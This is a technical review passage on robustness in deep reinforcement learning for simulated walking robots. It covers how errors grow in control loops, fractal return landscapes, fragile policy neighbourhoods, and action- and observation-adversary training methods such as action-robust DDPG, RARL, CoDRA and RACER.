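Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained policies on the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 (which learns a model of its environment) with three random seeds each. They then displaced the state by 0.0001 and measured the gap between the displaced and original trajectories over 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small.

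On two simple cart-and-pole tasks and a point-mass task, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small errors died out. On all three walker tasks and the cheetah task, every algorithm had a positive exponent. Even a perfectly stable walking gait has an exponent of zero rather than a negative one, because a robot placed a millimetre further forward on flat ground stays a millimetre ahead. The positive values therefore show that errors did grow. Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.161 on Walker Walk, at which an error grows a thousandfold in 43 steps, and 0.034 on Cheetah Run, where the same growth takes 205 steps. In a separate demonstration with a SAC policy run deterministically, changing the initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps.

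Expansion does not always cause a fall. The highest exponent that Young and Pugeault list, 0.169, belongs to a Dreamer V3 policy that scored 973 out of 1,000 on Walker Stand. They classify such motion as chaotic because nearby paths separate exponentially but remain within a bounded region. In this case, rewards were high throughout that region.

The exponent is also an imperfect guide to performance under noise. Young and Pugeault retrained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread of its predicted futures. The penalty lowered the exponent most on Walker Stand, from 0.169 to 0.065, but returns under noisy observations stayed about the same. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.024, yet returns under noise improved. Part of that improvement may reflect a better policy, since the noise-free return also rose. The exponent describes how tiny errors grow, while the observation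 noise in these tests had a standard deviation of up to 1.

### A stable gait can still fall

A walker can also fall when its loop contracts, if it contracts too slowly. Let x be the deviation from a stable gait, and suppose

x′ = ρx + noise

where the noise is independent at each step with standard deviation 0.01, and the walker is in danger once x leaves the range ±0.1. The contraction factor ρ is the fraction of a deviation that survives one step. In the long run, x has a standard deviation of 0.01/√(1 − ρ²).

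| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to halve a deviation | 7 | 69 |
| Long-run spread of x | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| Share of time outside ±0.1 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 16% |

The noise and the margin are the same in both columns. A test without noise would hardly distinguish the two gaits, because both return to x = 0 after a small displacement.

If leaving the range means a fall, the first crossing matters more than the share of time outside. At most about 1.3% of 1,000-step episodes include a crossing at ρ = 0.9, but nearly all do at ρ = 0.99, usually within the first 200 steps. Halving the noise at ρ = 0.99 cuts the share of time outside the range from 16% to about 0.5%, so a controller can seem safe at one noise level and fail in nearly every episode at twice that level.

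### What contacts and termination add

The linear model treats a large deviation as a scaled-up small one, which can fail when a legged robot makes or breaks contact with the ground. If two walkers' feet differ in height by a millimetre, one may clear the floor while the other catches a toe, and different forces then act on them. Contact can also reduce differences, as when a foot lands and sticks, losing its velocity.

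Early termination then turns a small difference in posture into a large difference in return. A Walker2d robot whose torso tilts just past the limit loses all later reward, while one that stays just within it may recover and lose only a few points.

In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) plotted the combined effect for a simulated humanoid. They changed a single weight of a trained policy by up to 1 in either direction and ran 1,000-step episodes. The resulting curve was highly irregular, with jumps, even though their simulator used a smoothed model of contact. The gradient backpropagated through the whole episode had a norm above one million. Backpropagation multiplies the same kind of step-by-step factors as the error rule above, so a loop that expands errors also makes gradients explode.

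### When the return can be fractal

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, relate error growth to the smoothness of the objective J(θ), the discounted total as a function of the policy's weights. The idea is a race between expansion and discounting. Measure distances so that the whole state space has size 1, and change the weights by a small amount δ. The two paths separate roughly as δ exp(Λt) and are completely different after T = ln(1/δ)/Λ steps. The rewards may be unrelated from then on, but discounting multiplies them by

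γᵀ = δ^η, with η = −ln γ / Λ

If Λ is greater than −ln γ, then η is below 1, and the theorem bounds the change in J by a constant times δ^η. This bound is weaker than the one for a smooth function, whose change is at most proportional to δ, and it allows J to be jagged at every scale, with no slope to follow.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is Λ ≈ 0.01, which is below all the walker and cheetah exponents listed for Dreamer V3. With Λ = 0.05, η is about 0.2, so making the weight change 1,000 times smaller reduces the bound by only a factor of four.

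The theorem applies when the policy is deterministic, the state stays in a bounded region, and the return is an infinite discounted sum. The dynamics, the reward and the policy must also change at a limited rate as their inputs change, and paths must separate no faster than exponentially. An episode that ends abruptly when the robot falls violates the condition on rates of change, but such a jump makes the return rougher. Wang and colleagues note that with a finite horizon and differentiable dynamics, the objective is smooth, though its gradient may still be enormous.

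The theorem also gives only an upper bound on how much J can vary. A constant reward satisfies every condition and gives a flat objective, so Young and Pugeault overstate the result when they describe the objective as fractal whenever Λ exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues do prove that the bound can be reached, using a one-variable system that starts exactly at an unstable equilibrium, where any displacement, however small, grows until the state hits its limit.

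In their Hopper experiment, they moved the weights of a deterministic network along an estimated gradient and plotted the discounted cost. The curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and looked non-differentiable at γ = 0.99. This result is suggestive, but they drew the network's weights at random, so the plot does not describe a trained gait.

The same bound holds for the value as a function of the starting state. This version is closer to motor noise because a torque error displaces the next state. Q may therefore not be smooth in the action when Λ exceeds the threshold. Very small errors could then reduce the value by more than the σ² rule for small noise predicts.

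The objective can remain non-smooth even when actions are random. Wang and colleagues construct a stochastic policy whose spread shrinks to zero as its parameters approach a deterministic limit, and they find the same exponent η near this limit. Randomness of a fixed size may smooth the objective, but only under further assumptions about the action distribution.

### Policies one update away from failure

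Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how return varies among policies whose weights are close to those of a trained policy. They took 600 policies from TD3, SAC and PPO, using ten checkpoints from each of 20 training runs per algorithm. They updated each policy in 1,000 alternative ways, always starting from the same weights but using a different batch of training data. They then ran each updated policy for up to 1,000 steps in Brax, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel. The start state was fixed, and the simulator and policies, including those from SAC and PPO, were deterministic, so any variation in return came from the change in weights.

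To count serious failures they defined the left-tail probability. If Y is the return after one update, it is

P(0 ≤ Y < ½ mode(Y))

where the mode is the most common return, estimated from a histogram with 100 bins. A value of 5% means that one update in 20 cuts the return to less than half its usual level. The mean would be a poorer reference point because the failures themselves lower it.

Policies with the same mean return differed widely in the spread and left-tail probability of their returns after an update. For many policies trained by each of the three algorithms, up to roughly 10% of updates caused a collapse. Rahn and colleagues compare two SAC policies for Hopper that have similar returns. One hops upright, and its returns stay close together after an update. The other has a curved posture and is sometimes faster, but its returns have a long tail of failures.

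They examined how TD3 policies fail. For each task they chose ten policies with a left-tail probability above zero and paired a successful episode with a failing one from the same neighbourhood. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected reward at almost the same rate until one made a sudden misstep. In walker2d the misstep ended the episode. In halfcheetah, which has no early termination, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered and resumed its earlier pace. Early termination therefore increases the reward lost after a misstep, but missteps also occur without it.

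The tails also appeared from start states other than the reference one. When Rahn and colleagues started ant and walker2d from states collected during three TD3 runs, they found similar failures, with no clear dependence on when in training each state was collected.

These experiments do not provide a basis for ranking the three algorithms by robustness. Each algorithm updated its own policy, and the learning rate was 0.0026 for PPO but 0.0003 for TD3 and SAC. A larger left tail might therefore reflect a larger update step rather than a more fragile gait.

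### Finding more stable policies nearby

A fragile policy's weights can often be moved to those of a more stable policy without the return dropping along the way. Rahn and colleagues took pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns but different stability and averaged their weights in varying proportions. When both policies came from the same training run, the return stayed high at every proportion, even for checkpoints at least 100,000 steps apart, and the return landscape around the averaged policy changed gradually from noisy to smooth. When they came from different runs, the return was very low over wide ranges of proportions.

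They checked this on each task with 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs, testing 100 intermediate policies per pair and adding slight noise to the weights. They counted a collapse whenever the return fell below 10% of the lower endpoint's return. Collapses were far rarer within a run than between runs. So a run seems to stay with a single family of gaits, which includes both stable and fragile versions.

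Interpolation needs a stable policy as its destination. The paper's other procedure works without one, by filtering the updates of ordinary TD3:

1. Apply many alternative updates to the current policy and record the returns.
2. Compute one proposed update, and estimate the distribution of returns around the resulting policy in the same way.
3. Compare the mean of the worst 10% of returns in the two distributions. If the proposed policy's figure is lower by more than a set tolerance, restore the old networks and replay buffer.

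Rahn and colleagues did not use the left-tail probability as the test, because a uniformly bad policy has little return to lose and would score well. They ran the procedure five times from each of at least ten starting policies per task. After only 40 gradient steps, it had reduced the left-tail probability more than TD3 without rejections did.

The procedure is expensive because each decision requires many full episodes. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, look for a cheaper method based on PPO. Their critic predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. The program then lowers the estimated advantage of an action, the amount by which it beats expectations, when the predicted distribution is lopsided (skewness) or has heavy tails (kurtosis). They measured the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten seeds:

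| Brax task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Distributional critic alone | With kurtosis penalty | With skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

The kurtosis penalty narrowed the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper and by 27% on Ant, but widened it by 56% on HalfCheetah. In this comparison, rejecting updates gave modest improvements on three tasks, but it too did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah.

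Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the critic's values correlate poorly with the actual returns. The correlation was 0.20 on Walker2D and 0.74 on HalfCheetah, which fits this explanation, but four tasks are too few to test it. Early termination, which the standard HalfCheetah lacks, could also matter.

### Errors in weights and errors in torques

These studies perturb the policy's weights rather than the torques, as the earlier plots of loss landscapes did. Changing the weights makes the walker repeat much the same error on every stride, whereas independent motor errors partly cancel out.

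In the model x′ = ρx + noise, a constant error of 0.001 at every step shifts x by 0.001/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99 the shift is 0.1, the entire safety margin, while independent noise of the same size produces a spread of only 0.007. At ρ = 0.9 the shift is 0.01 and the spread is 0.002. A policy could therefore have a large left-tail probability and still tolerate independent torque noise of similar size.

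Sensitivity to weight changes also depends on more than the gait. Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the actions of TD3 policies. On walker2d, the imitators' mean returns correlated almost perfectly with the originals' (0.97), but their left-tail probabilities correlated only weakly (0.22). Two networks can therefore perform about equally well but differ in how often a single update sharply lowers their return. Motor noise, by contrast, would affect both networks in the same way if their actions were identical. On halfcheetah, the left-tail probabilities were also strongly correlated (0.98). The comparison is only approximate because the imitators were not exact copies and received a different kind of update.

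Weight changes and action errors are still connected, because a change of weights affects the robot only through its actions. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) seek a formal link between a reward surface that is flat in the weights and a robust policy. In their simulations, policies with flatter reward surfaces were more robust to changes in action selection, dynamics and rewards. Perturbing the weights can therefore help show how a policy handles action errors, but a small change of weights cannot reproduce every sequence of errors that a motor might make.

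Rahn and colleagues used deterministic actions in every test, so their experiments provide little evidence about the effect of determinism at run time. SAC and PPO both learn with sampled actions, and both produced policies that one update could ruin. This is some evidence that random actions during training do not reliably protect a policy from small changes in its weights.

### Training on perturbed weights

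Evolution strategies perturb a network's weights during training. In each round, the algorithm makes many copies of the network, adds Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, runs each copy for one or more episodes, and moves the original weights towards those of the copies that did well. The objective is the average return over the perturbed weights, so a narrow peak in weight space adds little to it.

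Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared evolution strategies with PPO and several variants on sequences of changing tasks. They define a policy's neighbourhood width as the size of random weight change, relative to each layer's weight norm, at which half of the altered copies no longer solve the task. All the tests used deterministic actions. Across 13 settings in simple control and grid navigation tasks, the median width for evolution strategies was 3.9 times that for PPO.

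PPO trains with random actions, but this did not give it the same tolerance of altered weights. A genetic algorithm, which mutates its best networks and keeps the fittest, had wider neighbourhoods than PPO on CartPole, Acrobot and the grid task. On MountainCar, its neighbourhood was only about a third as wide as PPO's. For that task, Nisioti and colleagues used a version that could shrink its mutations, and the mutations stayed at their minimum size for the second half of training. These results suggest that tolerance of weight changes depends on continuing to train with weight changes of a relevant size.

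The evidence for locomotion is weaker. On HalfCheetah, Nisioti and colleagues measured how much the actions changed when they added noise of standard deviation 0.03 to every weight. By this measure, the solutions found by evolution strategies were 1.3 to 1.8 times as wide as PPO's, but the ratio fell to between 1.05 and 1.35 with noise of 0.1. The measure does not involve running episodes with the altered weights, so it leaves out how errors grow in the closed loop. Evolution strategies also earned lower returns than PPO on HalfCheetah, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to finely tuned solutions, which lie on narrow peaks that gradient steps can climb but evolution strategies smooth over.

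## Adversaries that alter the action

Random errors sometimes push a robot in a harmless direction. An adversary picks the worst direction and moment, so it can do more damage with errors of the same size. Training against an adversary also helps test whether determinism causes fragility, because the policy can stay deterministic while only the training changes.

### Replacing an action or mixing it with another

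Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two such problems. Both are zero-sum games, in which whatever the agent gains the adversary loses. The agent looks for the policy π with the best worst case,

max over π, min over π̄ of E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, u_t) ]

where π̄ is the adversary's policy and u is the action that the body executes. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses b, then:

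- in the probabilistic action-robust problem, or PR-MDP, u is b with probability α and a otherwise;
- in the noisy action-robust problem, or NR-MDP, u = (1−α)a + αb.

In both games the agent sees the true state, which an attack on its observations would hide.

The PR-MDP is meant to model abrupt forces, such as a sudden push. The NR-MDP is meant to model a constant interfering force or a wrong estimate of the robot's mass, since a heavier robot moves as though something were pushing against it. Both models match these disturbances only loosely. At α = 0.1, the PR-MDP adversary controls about 12 of the 125 actions that Walker2d takes each second, usually one at a time. The chance that it controls a given run of ten steps (0.08 seconds) is 10⁻¹⁰, so it can apply full-strength jolts but almost never a sustained push. The NR-MDP adversary acts at every step and can push in the same direction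 each time, but it changes a torque by at most 0.2, and by at most 0.1 when the agent commands zero.

Tessler and colleagues show that the PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the rewards and dynamics can be any in a given set. The PR-MDP's set contains every mixture of the original model, with weight 1−α, and the model that some other policy would produce, with weight α. A designer only has to choose α, whereas other robust methods need a range of masses or frictions. But the set may not contain the disturbance the designer cares about. In a deterministic simulator, every model in the set leads to the original next state with probability at least 1−α. A robot with even a slightly heavier leg would almost never reach exactly that state, so the robustness guarantee does not cover it.

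### Why replacement leaves a deterministic policy optimal

In the PR-MDP the body executes either the agent's action or the adversary's, never a blend. The best worst-case value of a state therefore splits into two terms:

V(s) = (1−α) max_a Q(s,a) + α min_b Q(s,b)

with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]. The agent's choice affects only the first term and the adversary's only the second. As in an ordinary MDP, randomizing cannot improve on the maximum, so the agent always has an optimal deterministic policy. The order of play doesn't matter either, because neither player could use knowledge of the other's current move. The proof assumes a finite number of states, and rewards and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the action, so for a simulated walker the result is an idealization.

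The same separation limits the protection that the PR-MDP gives. In the earlier example of a narrow bump of height 1.0 and a broad one of height 0.8, with Q held fixed and α = 0.1, aiming at the narrow bump has an expected value of about 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90, and aiming at the broad one has an expected value of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, since the adversary's own action adds almost nothing in either case. The agent should choose the narrow bump, because where it aims makes no difference when its action is replaced.

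The NR-MDP adversary can instead move the executed torque by 0.1 in either direction. If the agent compensates for the factor of 0.9 to centre the executed torque on a peak, it can guarantee only 0.14 at the narrow bump but 0.76 at the broad one. Of the two games, only the NR-MDP penalizes an action that a small error would make much worse.

The PR-MDP's Q-function includes the risk that an adversary will replace later actions, so it favours states from which the body can recover. TD3's target policy smoothing has a similar effect because it also disturbs later actions but not the current one.

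### When a coin toss beats any single action

In the NR-MDP, the effect of the agent's choice depends on the adversary's, and a stochastic policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one. Tessler and colleagues prove this with an example that has a single state, actions in [−1,1] and a reward of u², where u is the executed action.

Suppose α = 0.1. The best deterministic choice is 1 or −1. If the agent plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the body executes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin between 1 and −1, its expected reward against any b is

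½(0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b²

The adversary's best choice is b = 0, so the coin guarantees 0.81. The printed proof omits the square on b, but its conclusion is correct. For any α up to 0.5, the deterministic policy guarantees (1−2α)² and the coin guarantees (1−α)².

The coin helps only if the adversary chooses b before seeing the result. An adversary that sees the result chooses −1 against 1 and 1 against −1, which brings the reward back to 0.64. A heavier leg resembles this second adversary because it resists the motor in whichever direction the motor turns. A gust of wind that doesn't depend on the motor's command is closer to the first. In this example, then, randomness doesn't help against extra mass, although mass is one of the disturbances the NR-MDP is supposed to represent.

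The example also depends on a reward that curves upwards. If Q is instead concave in the executed action, then by Jensen's inequality, replacing a random action with its mean never lowers the expected value, whatever b the adversary has committed to. Randomizing can help only when good actions lie on either side of a worse one. Mean-action evaluation does badly in that case, because the mean of the coin policy is 0, and the adversary can then hold the reward at 0.

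### Action-robust DDPG

Tessler and colleagues give an algorithm that provably solves the PR-MDP for problems small enough to solve exactly. It repeatedly finds the agent's best response to a fixed adversary, then moves the adversary a fraction η of the way towards the lowest-value action in each state. Each round multiplies the error in the value by at most 1 − η + γη, which is 0.99 when γ = 0.99 and η = 1.

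The deep-learning version, action-robust DDPG, adds an adversary network μ̄ to DDPG. The adversary and the actor μ are both deterministic, and they share a critic Q(s,u) that evaluates the executed action.

1. For the PR-MDP, the program executes μ(s) with probability 1−α and μ̄(s) otherwise. For the NR-MDP it executes the mixture (1−α)μ(s) + αμ̄(s). In either case it may add exploration noise, and it stores the action it executed.
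2. The critic moves towards a target that includes the adversary's later actions. With Q′ for the slow-moving copy of the critic, and slow copies of μ and μ̄ supplying the next actions, the target is r + γ[(1−α)Q′(s′, μ(s′)) + αQ′(s′, μ̄(s′))] for the PR-MDP and r + γQ′(s′, (1−α)μ(s′) + αμ̄(s′)) for the NR-MDP.
3. The actor climbs the gradient (1−α) E[∇θ μ(s) · ∇u Q(s,u)].
4. After N actor updates, the adversary takes one step down the corresponding gradient, with α in place of 1−α and μ̄ in place of μ.

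The two versions evaluate the critic's slope at different actions. In the PR-MDP version, each network uses the slope at its own action. The actor's update is therefore the ordinary deterministic policy gradient multiplied by 0.9 (at α = 0.1), and all the robustness must come from the critic and the data. In the NR-MDP version, both networks use the slope at the mixed action, so the actor is updated to improve an action that the adversary has disturbed.

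The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks or the NR-MDP, where updating the adversary would require solving a small game in every state. The NR-MDP version also searches only among deterministic policies, and the coin example shows that these may not include the best policy. In that example, starting from a positive executed action, the gradient steps end with the actor at 1 and the adversary at −1, giving a reward of 0.64.

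### Tests on Hopper and other robots

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper. They tried five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, several ratios of actor to adversary updates, and three exploration settings: no noise, Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, and noise in the network's weights. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary but with body masses not used in training. The baseline was DDPG with weight noise, the strongest form of DDPG in their experiments.

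The PR-MDP version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and got worse outside that range. The NR-MDP version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could alter its performance drastically, with no clear pattern. The remaining tests used α = 0.1 for both versions, with ten actor updates per adversary update for the PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP.

They then used the same settings on other MuJoCo tasks without further tuning. In one set of tests, a random action replaced the policy's action with a given probability. In another, they changed the robot's mass. Both versions did better than DDPG on most tasks, even without any disturbance.

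The adversary is used only during training, and the final controller is a deterministic actor. The DDPG policy it outperformed is also deterministic, so the improvement must come from the training. It is less clear how much of the improvement is robustness. A policy that gets more reward without disturbances will often get more with them too, and DDPG lacks TD3's protections against overestimation. The baselines did not include SAC, which other researchers later tested against these methods under changed masses.

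Some of the gain seems to come from exploration. On Hopper, the PR-MDP version beat the baseline even without exploration noise, since the adversary's interruptions supplied enough variety. To separate this effect from the change in the objective, Tessler and colleagues also trained both versions on data that the actor collected without interference. The NR-MDP version kept most of its advantage, but the PR-MDP version also needed the adversary's actions in the data. Judging by the gradients, this may be because the PR-MDP version without those data differs from DDPG mainly in the critic's target, whereas the NR-MDP version still disturbs every action that the actor's update evaluates.

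On InvertedPendulum, the PR-MDP version did worse than DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the task, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 is so strong that the agent never learns to balance. In another test, they reversed the update ratio, giving the adversary more updates than the actor, and performance dropped, although in theory the order of optimization makes no difference in the PR-MDP. The actor may have had too few updates, since the total amount of training stayed the same.

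### The number of episodes that replacement requires

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* that an adversary need not make learning much slower in the PR-MDP, at least when a table can list all the states and actions. This holds even though the agent has to learn what its opponent can do as well as what it can do itself.

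Their algorithm, ARRLC, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every Q-value. The agent picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary picks the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability ρ, their symbol for α. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values of the starting state serves as a certificate, because with high probability the current policy is no further than this from the best robust policy.

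With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, ARRLC needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes to come within a small ε of the best robust value, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this order, even in an MDP without an adversary. A general method for two-player games needs about A times as many episodes, because each pair of actions may lead to a different outcome. In the PR-MDP, only one player's action takes effect at each step, so both players can use the same table of Q-values.

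One of their test problems, Cliff Walking, shows how replacing actions leads to a more cautious policy. A player crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares, with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. The player loses one point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the player back to the start. On the shortest route, ten moves begin directly above the cliff. If each move is replaced by a step down with probability 0.2, the player has an 89% chance of falling at least once on this route. Going one row higher takes only two extra moves, and the player can still move back up after a single replaced step. The best robust policy can be deterministic in every square and still keep away from the edge.

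Liu and colleagues trained ARRLC with ρ = 0.2 on this problem and on Inverted Pendulum, with up to 100 steps per episode. They then tested the policies with random replacements and with a fixed adversary, which stepped downwards on the grid and pushed the cart left with a force of 0.5 newtons. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than a similar algorithm trained without an adversary. Its success on the pendulum suggests that the PR-MDP itself can work for this task, on which action-robust DDPG failed, although the learning methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

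The theory does not scale to a walker. Dividing each of Walker2d's 17 observations into just ten intervals would already give 10¹⁷ states.

### Adversaries that overpower the agent

An adversary that alters actions can affect the agent's body only through its motors. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2017, the adversary instead applies its own forces to the body, including where no motor acts. Training alternates between the agent and the adversary, improving one while the other stays fixed.

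Such training is often unstable, partly because gradient steps in a game can move the players away from the solution. Suppose the agent adjusts a number x to raise the product xy, while the adversary adjusts y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. But if the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, each step increases their distance from the solution by about 0.5%, and after 1,000 steps they are roughly 145 times as far away as at the start.

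The adversary can also learn too fast. If it can knock a walker over at any time, the replay buffer fills with falls. The critic then learns little about walking well, and the actor gets no useful gradient from it.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, address this second problem by making large forces less attractive to the adversary. Their method, CoDRA, is based on the ratio J₁/J₂, where J₁ is the discounted total cost of controlling the system and J₂ is the discounted total of the squared force. The controller tries to lower the ratio and the adversary tries to raise it. They follow the gradients of its logarithm:

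controller: ∇J₁/J₁

adversary: ∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

The controller's gradient points in the same direction as it would without the ratio. The adversary gains from a larger force only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force does. A 1% increase in force raises J₂ by about 2%, so the cost must rise by more than 2% for the adversary to gain.

Maximizing the ratio as written would lead the adversary to apply almost no force, because some cost remains at zero force and the ratio grows without limit as the force approaches zero. The implementation uses J₁ + 1 and J₂ + 1 as the denominators, with batch averages in place of J₁ and J₂. The adversary in effect maximizes (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1), which stays finite. Lee and Lee take the idea from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits how strongly any disturbance can affect a system, but they do not claim its guarantees.

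### CoDRA on two pendulums

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a single and a double pendulum, each balanced on a moving cart. They compared it with plain DDPG, RARL, both versions of action-robust DDPG at α = 0.1, and two methods without an adversary. One, domain randomization, changed the masses in every training episode, and the other applied a random force at every step. All seven used the same network sizes and learned deterministic policies, with 20 seeds each. In the tests, a constant sideways force replaced the adversary.

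On the double pendulum, an episode ends with a penalty of 10 if the tip falls to a height of one metre. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force. The table gives means and standard deviations over seeds.

| Constant force | CoDRA | Lowest cost among the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.90 (random force) |
| 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 2.54 ± 1.45 (random force) |
| 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | 5.13 ± 1.47 (RARL) |
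| 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | 8.01 ± 0.91 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's controllers fell in 8% of episodes, while those of DDPG, RARL, domain randomization and the two action-robust methods fell in 54% to 100%. All of these controllers are deterministic, so determinism alone cannot explain the wide variation in fall rates. CoDRA's advantage shrank sharply at a force of 6, just outside the training range of ±5.

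CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses, although its average over all nine was not statistically distinguishable from that of random-force training. The exception was a pendulum with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, for which CoDRA's cost was 6.17 and that of the PR-MDP version of DDPG was 1.65.

On the single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode, the picture was different:

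| Method | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Action-robust DDPG, PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Action-robust DDPG, NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Lower costs are better. Results varied widely across seeds; CoDRA's cost without a disturbance, for example, was 1.91 ± 3.92. None of CoDRA's differences from the best baseline reached the usual level of statistical significance.

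Without any disturbance, the action-robust methods had average costs about 7 and 13 times that of DDPG on this task, and they were no better than DDPG at a force of 6. This is consistent with the earlier failure on InvertedPendulum. The comparison isn't entirely fair to them, because they trained against altered motor commands, while the test pushed the pole itself, as the adversaries of RARL and CoDRA had done in training. Lee and Lee also used a single value of α for both tasks.

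A robust policy cannot beat the best nominal policy in a test without disturbances. So when adversarial training improves nominal performance, as it did on most of Tessler and colleagues' tasks, ordinary training must have stopped short of the best policy. The same happened on the double pendulum, where DDPG's cost without a disturbance was about 30 times CoDRA's, so DDPG had not learned the undisturbed task well in its 100,000 training steps. The single pendulum left much less room for improvement, and there CoDRA's average nominal cost was higher than DDPG's. Adversarial training can therefore worsen nominal performance when ordinary training already learns the task well.

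### Easing off when the robot is about to fall

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, try to control the adversary's timing rather than its total force. They plotted the states a simulated walker visited during RARL training. In many of them, the walker's torso was low and it had almost no forward speed, which suggests that the adversary applied much of its force to a walker that had already fallen or was about to.

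Their method, RACER, defines a risk R(s) that rises when a quantity such as torso height crosses a safety threshold. If the agent's reward is r, the adversary receives −(r + R(s)). The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is in danger, which gives it a reason to hold back until the robot recovers. Because the two rewards no longer sum to zero, the adversary is not trained to produce the agent's true worst case. In a test on the walker, this rule led to higher returns than ignoring risk. Rewarding the adversary for attacking in dangerous states made training much less stable.

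RACER's second change penalizes disagreement between its two critics. The learning target uses the lower of their two estimates, so it becomes too pessimistic when they disagree. Estimates of 98 and 102 give a target based on 98, while estimates of 90 and 110 give one based on 90, even though both pairs average 100. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary increases this disagreement. Their penalty is the squared difference between the critics' estimates, scaled by the typical size of those estimates.

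Wu and colleagues trained their agents with SAC and built RACER on QARL, a form of RARL that gradually makes the adversary more rational. They compared it with QARL, RARL and two other variants: CAT, which follows a hand-made schedule of increasing strength, and MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to the gradients. After training with five seeds, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. These are the average returns of RACER and of the best competing adversarial method:

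| Task | RACER | Best other adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 299.9 ± 46.7 | 257.7 ± 50.3 (RARL) |
| Hopper-Stand | 190.1 ± 190.7 | 153.4 ± 111.5 (RARL) |
| Cheetah-Run | 310.1 ± 27.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 (QARL) |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 (QARL) |

RACER has the highest average on all four tasks, but each lead is smaller than the standard deviation of RACER's own results. With five seeds, that is weak evidence of an improvement. The original RARL came second on two tasks, ahead of all three methods designed to stabilize it. Wu and colleagues also list plain SAC, with 260.9 on Walker-Run, but that score comes from a test without an adversary, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training made the agents more robust than SAC.

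## Adversaries that alter the observation

An attack on the observation changes the policy's input without altering the motors. The walker is in state s, but the policy receives s + δ and commands the wrong torque. The size of the error depends on how steeply the policy's output changes with its input, which ordinary training does not directly limit.

### How a false reading becomes a wrong torque

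For a small δ,

μ(s + δ) ≈ μ(s) + Kδ

where K is the same policy slope as in the closed loop, written out as a matrix (the Jacobian) with one entry for each torque and input.

Suppose the adversary may change every input by up to ε. For one torque with slopes k₁, …, kₙ, the largest shift comes from moving each input by ε in whichever direction pushes the torque the same way:

largest shift = ε (|k₁| + … + |kₙ|)

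If a linear policy has 17 inputs, as in Walker2d, with a weight of 0.5 on each, an adversary that can change each input by up to ε = 0.05 can shift the torque by as much as 17 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, about a fifth of its range from −1 to 1. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical (root mean square) shift is 0.05 × 0.5 × √17 ≈ 0.10. The adversary can produce the full shift at every step, while random signs produce it about once in 65,536 steps, or about once in 65 full episodes.

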